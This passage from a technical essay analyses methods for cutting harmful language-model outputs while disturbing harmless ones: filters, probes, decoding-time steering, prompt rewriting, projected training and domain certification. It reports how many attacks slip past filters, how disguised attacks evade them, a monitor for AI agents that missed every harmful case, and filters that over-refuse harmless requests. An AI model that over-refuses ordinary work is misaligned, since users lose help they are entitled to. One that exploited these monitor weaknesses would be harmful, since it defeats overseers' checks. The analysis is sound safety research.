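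Even if every flagged query were harmless, replacing those responses with refusals would change the model's output distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.0005. But a service with a billion exchanges a day would then refuse half a million harmless queries daily.

The share of harm that such a filter misses is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. At a threshold that blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of these exchanges. If all of them would otherwise have been harmful, the filter rule gives $R = 0.999/0.014 \approx 71$. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three had learned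 from similar data. This reduces the earlier concern that a second scorer will repeat the first one's mistakes.

People paid to attack the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. These counts are too small to show an improvement, because if the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

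Google's figures are more complete. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested filters for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The last two columns apply the filter rule, with ordinary coding prompts as the harmless group, so $R$ here is the reduction in the odds that an accepted prompt is an attack:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts blocked | Harmless security prompts blocked | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | $R$, plain | $R$, disguised |
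|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 12 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 27.6% | 10 | 3.6 |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 12 | 2.3 |

Flash blocked one in seven harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened, but only three in a thousand ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds by counting a blocked ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. They also found that using Flash only when a probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

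A filter that makes harmful outputs twelve times rarer falls far short of a thousandfold reduction, but it can be combined with training. If training had already made a model's harmful outputs a hundred times rarer, adding the filter would bring the total reduction to 1,200-fold. This assumes the filter catches the harmful outputs that remain after training as often as it catches those that training removes, which is optimistic if the same disguises work against both the model and the filter.

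A filter can also rank cases well but miss every harmful one at the threshold where it is used. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents that ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 92% of the time. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, that corresponds to $d = 2$, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch 64% of harmful cases. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19–20%. The test had two fewer harmful cases than the 40 its designers had required in advance, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance.

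A filter protects only the traffic that goes through it. Constantin (2026) reported that, over 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

### Intervening while the model writes

A filter applied to a finished response can only discard it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that checks each token before it is added to the response. A classifier estimates the value $V_t$, the probability that the response will be harmless if the model continues normally after token $t$. (This is one minus the expected harm $h_t$ in Young's analysis of shallow training.) The software draws a token and, if its value is below a threshold $c$, rejects it and draws again. The resulting distribution is the closest to the original, in KL divergence, of all next-token distributions that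 avoid tokens below the threshold.

If the values are exact, there is a limit on how many harmless responses the filter disturbs. For a prompt with starting rate $p$,

$$\text{share of harmless responses disturbed} \;\leq\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, a threshold of 50% disturbs at most 0.1% of harmless responses, and a threshold of 90% at most 0.9%.

A finished response has a value of 0 if it is harmful and 1 if it is harmless, so with a perfect classifier, any threshold above zero removes all harm. The threshold only determines how early the filter acts. Suppose 1% of responses start with a certain opening, and half of its continuations are harmful, so $p$ is 0.5%. A threshold below 50% lets the model write the opening and then blocks the harmful continuations. This changes the model by 0.0069 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.0050. A threshold just above 50%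 blocks the opening, which changes the model by 0.0101 nats and also blocks 0.5% of harmless responses, the most the bound allows.

Real classifiers only estimate the value, so Einbinder and colleagues use a set of known harmless responses to choose a threshold that keeps the disturbed share at a level the developer picks. Measured shares stayed close to that level. But the safety gains in this table came with very permissive levels:

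| Test prompts | Harmless before | Harmless after | Reduction in odds of harm | Harmless responses the filter may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 2.7-fold | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 4.5-fold | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 2.0-fold | 65% |

This change is hardly confined, but at similar levels of safety, value filtering kept responses closer to the original model's than the alternatives did. The alternatives adjust the probability of every token according to its value, so they also shift harmless text, much as the linear tilt did. These results call for some caution because the same small Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the responses.

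### Rewriting risky prompts

*Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) describes a method for image generators that changes the prompt. A language model proposes small edits to a risky prompt until it looks safe, the unmodified generator draws the image, and a second model checks the result. If the check fails, the process starts again.

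They also prove that for any generator,

$$\text{unsafe rate} \;\geq\; \text{reference model's unsafe rate} - \text{total variation distance}.$$

Any real cut in unsafe images therefore changes the distribution of images. The minimum change is $p - q$, as for language models, averaged over prompts. Lee, Yoon and Kang use this inequality to explain why safety training often worsens images for harmless prompts, but it doesn't require those images to get worse, because a generator could make the entire change on the risky prompts.

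Their own results are good evidence that the change can be confined to harmful outputs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image generator, prompt projection cut the share of unsafe images on one set of risky prompts from 51% to 4%, reducing the odds 25-fold. It left 97.7% of harmless captions unchanged. A standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better, rose only from 32.3 to 32.5. AlignGuard, which alters the generator itself, left 7% of images unsafe and raised the measure to 38.8.

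Lee, Yoon and Kang say that projection produces 16.7–60.0% fewer unsafe images than strong model-level methods. In their table, however, that range matches the comparison with the best competitor of any kind, which was usually a prompt filter. Compared with AlignGuard alone, the reductions range from 43% to 82% across three generators and three sets of prompts. Projection still leaves 2–6% of images unsafe on these prompts. When a request is entirely for unsafe content, the user may get a picture of something else.

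### Training that protects other abilities

Filters and rewriting need extra software every time the model runs, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without that software. A developer may therefore want to train the model in a way that changes only its harmful outputs.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with orthogonal gradient projection. Besides the gradient $g$ of the safety loss, the method computes gradients on small sets of general tasks, with about 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and removes from the safety step everything that points along those directions:

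$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top} g),$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the general-task gradients. A small enough step along $\tilde g$ leaves the losses on the general tasks unchanged. This holds only for the chosen tasks and only near the current weights, so the method recomputes the directions every few steps.

Sun and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to two models, using 10,000 safety examples. Higher is better throughout:

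| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Ordinary training | With projection | Llama-3.1-8B before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Science reasoning (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
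| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Ordinary safety training hurt instruction-following most. Projection recovered nearly all of that loss for Qwen and about 60% for Llama, but it also lowered Llama's safety on WildChat by nearly 14 points. Reasoning declined much less. Qwen lost about three points on GPQA with or without projection, and Llama's GPQA scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much.

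The headline result for Qwen, a rise in "average gain" from 34% to 43%, overstates the benefit of projection. The figure averages relative changes over ten tests, and about 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, where accuracy is 3.0% with projection and 0.5% without it. The instruction-following scores are better evidence for projection.

LoRA limited forgetting in the experiments on learning new facts, but it did badly here. After the same two stages with LoRA, Llama scored 16.8% on instruction-following and 10.3% on GPQA. The GPQA score is far below chance, which suggests that the model was refusing or failing to answer in the required form, not that it had forgotten the science.

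Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, studied the opposite problem: how to teach a model something new without spoiling its good behaviour. In one experiment they trained Gemma-2B to find greatest common divisors, using data in which users who proposed an answer and asked for confirmation were always right. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. In another experiment, training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions.

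To prevent this spread, they used a small set of examples of good behaviour, about 300 in the medical case. Mixing these into the training data didn't help, and giving them more weight helped only by weakening the new skill. A KL penalty on the same examples worked better. Every method still involved some trade-off between preventing the spread and learning the new skill. In the maths experiment, gradient projection gave the best balance, but the uncertainty was large because there were only six training runs.

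A simpler experiment by Azarbal and colleagues suggests why confinement is hard. They taught a model a rule that assigned colours to points, depending on a trigger word, until it was 100% accurate. When they then changed the rule for one category of words, positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding training examples with a single word from another category protected accuracy on that word but usually little else. A developer who wants to protect harmless behaviour this way needs examples that cover it broadly, or at least resemble the behaviour that training is likely to disturb.

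### When the boundary is too wide

Filters are most likely to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like the security questions that Flash blocked, but some also block many ordinary requests. Two image filters that Lee, Yoon and Kang compared with their method refused 13.5% and 32.9% of harmless captions chosen at random from a standard collection of photographs. These rates correspond to total variation distances of 0.135 and 0.329, more than a hundred times the 0.001 needed to remove a recognisable harm that occurs in 0.1% of outputs.

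Training can also make models favour refusal beyond harmful requests in a less visible way. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety-trained models had become much more likely to produce words that begin a refusal, even after prompts of random tokens, which contained nothing to refuse. The models had partly learned a general tendency to refuse, regardless of the request.

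Suppose training makes the odds of starting with "Sorry" ten times higher on every prompt. If the model used to refuse a harmful request 90% of the time, it now refuses 98.9% of the time, and safety tests improve. But the same training also raises its refusal rate on a harmless request from 1% to 9%.

Tran and colleagues' remedy needs no training. They measure the average shift in each token's score on random prompts, separately for each position in the response, and subtract it while the model writes. This improved helpfulness and preserved safety, so at least part of the lost helpfulness was not necessary for safety. If the average shift had been responsible for all of the safety gain, subtracting it would have brought the harmful responses back.

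Other changes to training only traded helpfulness for safety. A weaker KL penalty made the models safer and less helpful. Tran and colleagues also removed 577 of 26,872 training pairs, about 2%, because the supposedly safer response was clearly less safe. With the same settings, this made the model noticeably safer, but it was usually no more helpful than a model trained on all the pairs at the same level of safety.

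Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's last-generation filter refused 0.073% of production traffic, while a version that read each response together with its prompt refused 0.038%. Attackers also found serious weaknesses in the newer version about half as often per attempt, though they found only two in all. Adding a KL term on harmless prompts during training also improved ThinkSafe's combined score for harm and over-refusal.

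### Does a low average cover every prompt?

Each of these figures is an average over a set of prompts. Tran and colleagues tested safety-trained models on 4,488 prompts in 66 categories and found that models with good average scores were still weak in some categories, especially adult content. The only model that was safe in every category was less helpful than it had been before safety training. The weakness on adult content was also hard to predict, because the original model had not handled it especially badly and the training data contained about as many examples of it as of other subjects.

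A user trying to cause harm will look for such weak spots. Roughly speaking, Wolf and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that if a model retains any probability of a behaviour, however small, some prompt makes that behaviour likely.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two distributions, one badly behaved and one well behaved. It assumes that the bad one has a weight above zero, that it keeps behaving badly as the conversation goes on, and that its text differs detectably from the other's. Text in the prompt then acts as evidence for one distribution or the other, and enough evidence for the bad one outweighs its small starting weight. Reaching even odds takes 13.8 nats of evidence from a starting weight of one in a million, and 20.7 nats from one in a billion. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore makes the shortest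 prompt that reaches even odds only about one and a half times as long.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the two distributions differ detectably. If a model inserted an insult into one response in a million at random, no prompt could make the insult more likely. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, or whether it would fit within the length a model accepts. It applies only to the model, so it doesn't rule out protection by a separate system that the prompt can't influence.

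### A guarantee for all prompts

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built such a system for chatbots with a narrow subject. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model $G$, trained from scratch on text about that subject alone. The main model $L$ proposes a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. The guide then rates the response without seeing the prompt, and the system accepts it only if

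$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN,$$

where $k$ sets the strictness. After $T$ rejections, it declines to answer. An accepted response can't have had a probability above $2^{kN} G(y)$ on any single attempt, so the finished system $M$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

A cleverly written prompt can change what the main model proposes, but it can't change the right-hand side.

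For a 20-token response with $k = 5$ and one attempt, if the guide assigns each token a probability of about one in a thousand because the text is outside its subject, the bound is about $10^{-30}$. If it assigns each token a probability of one in ten, as it might for text on its subject, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. They wanted every off-topic response in a test set to have a probability below a chosen limit, whatever the prompt. A limit of one in 100,000 meant rejecting 15% of valid medical answers. On PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, a question counted only if the model chose the right option and the system accepted the full written answer:

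| Limit on each off-topic response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| One in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| One in ten billion | 47.7% |

Tightening the limit led to a loss of another 19 points, because the guide is a poor judge and the limit has to hold for every prompt. With a perfect judge and a limit that applied only to the average over prompts, the loss from this last step would have been close to zero.

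The limit also applies to each exact response, not to off-topic responses as a group. If a million wordings of the same dangerous answer each had a probability of one in ten billion, their combined probability would be one in ten thousand. Emde and colleagues can't compute the combined probability because there are far too many possible responses to add up.

VALID controls the topic of a response but not its quality. A guide that isn't given the prompt would accept "Once a year" from a tax chatbot even if the question was how often to shower. The guide also often fails to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could stay on topic and still give dangerous advice. The method is less useful for a general assistant, because a guide trained on everything such an assistant may discuss would reject very little text as off topic.
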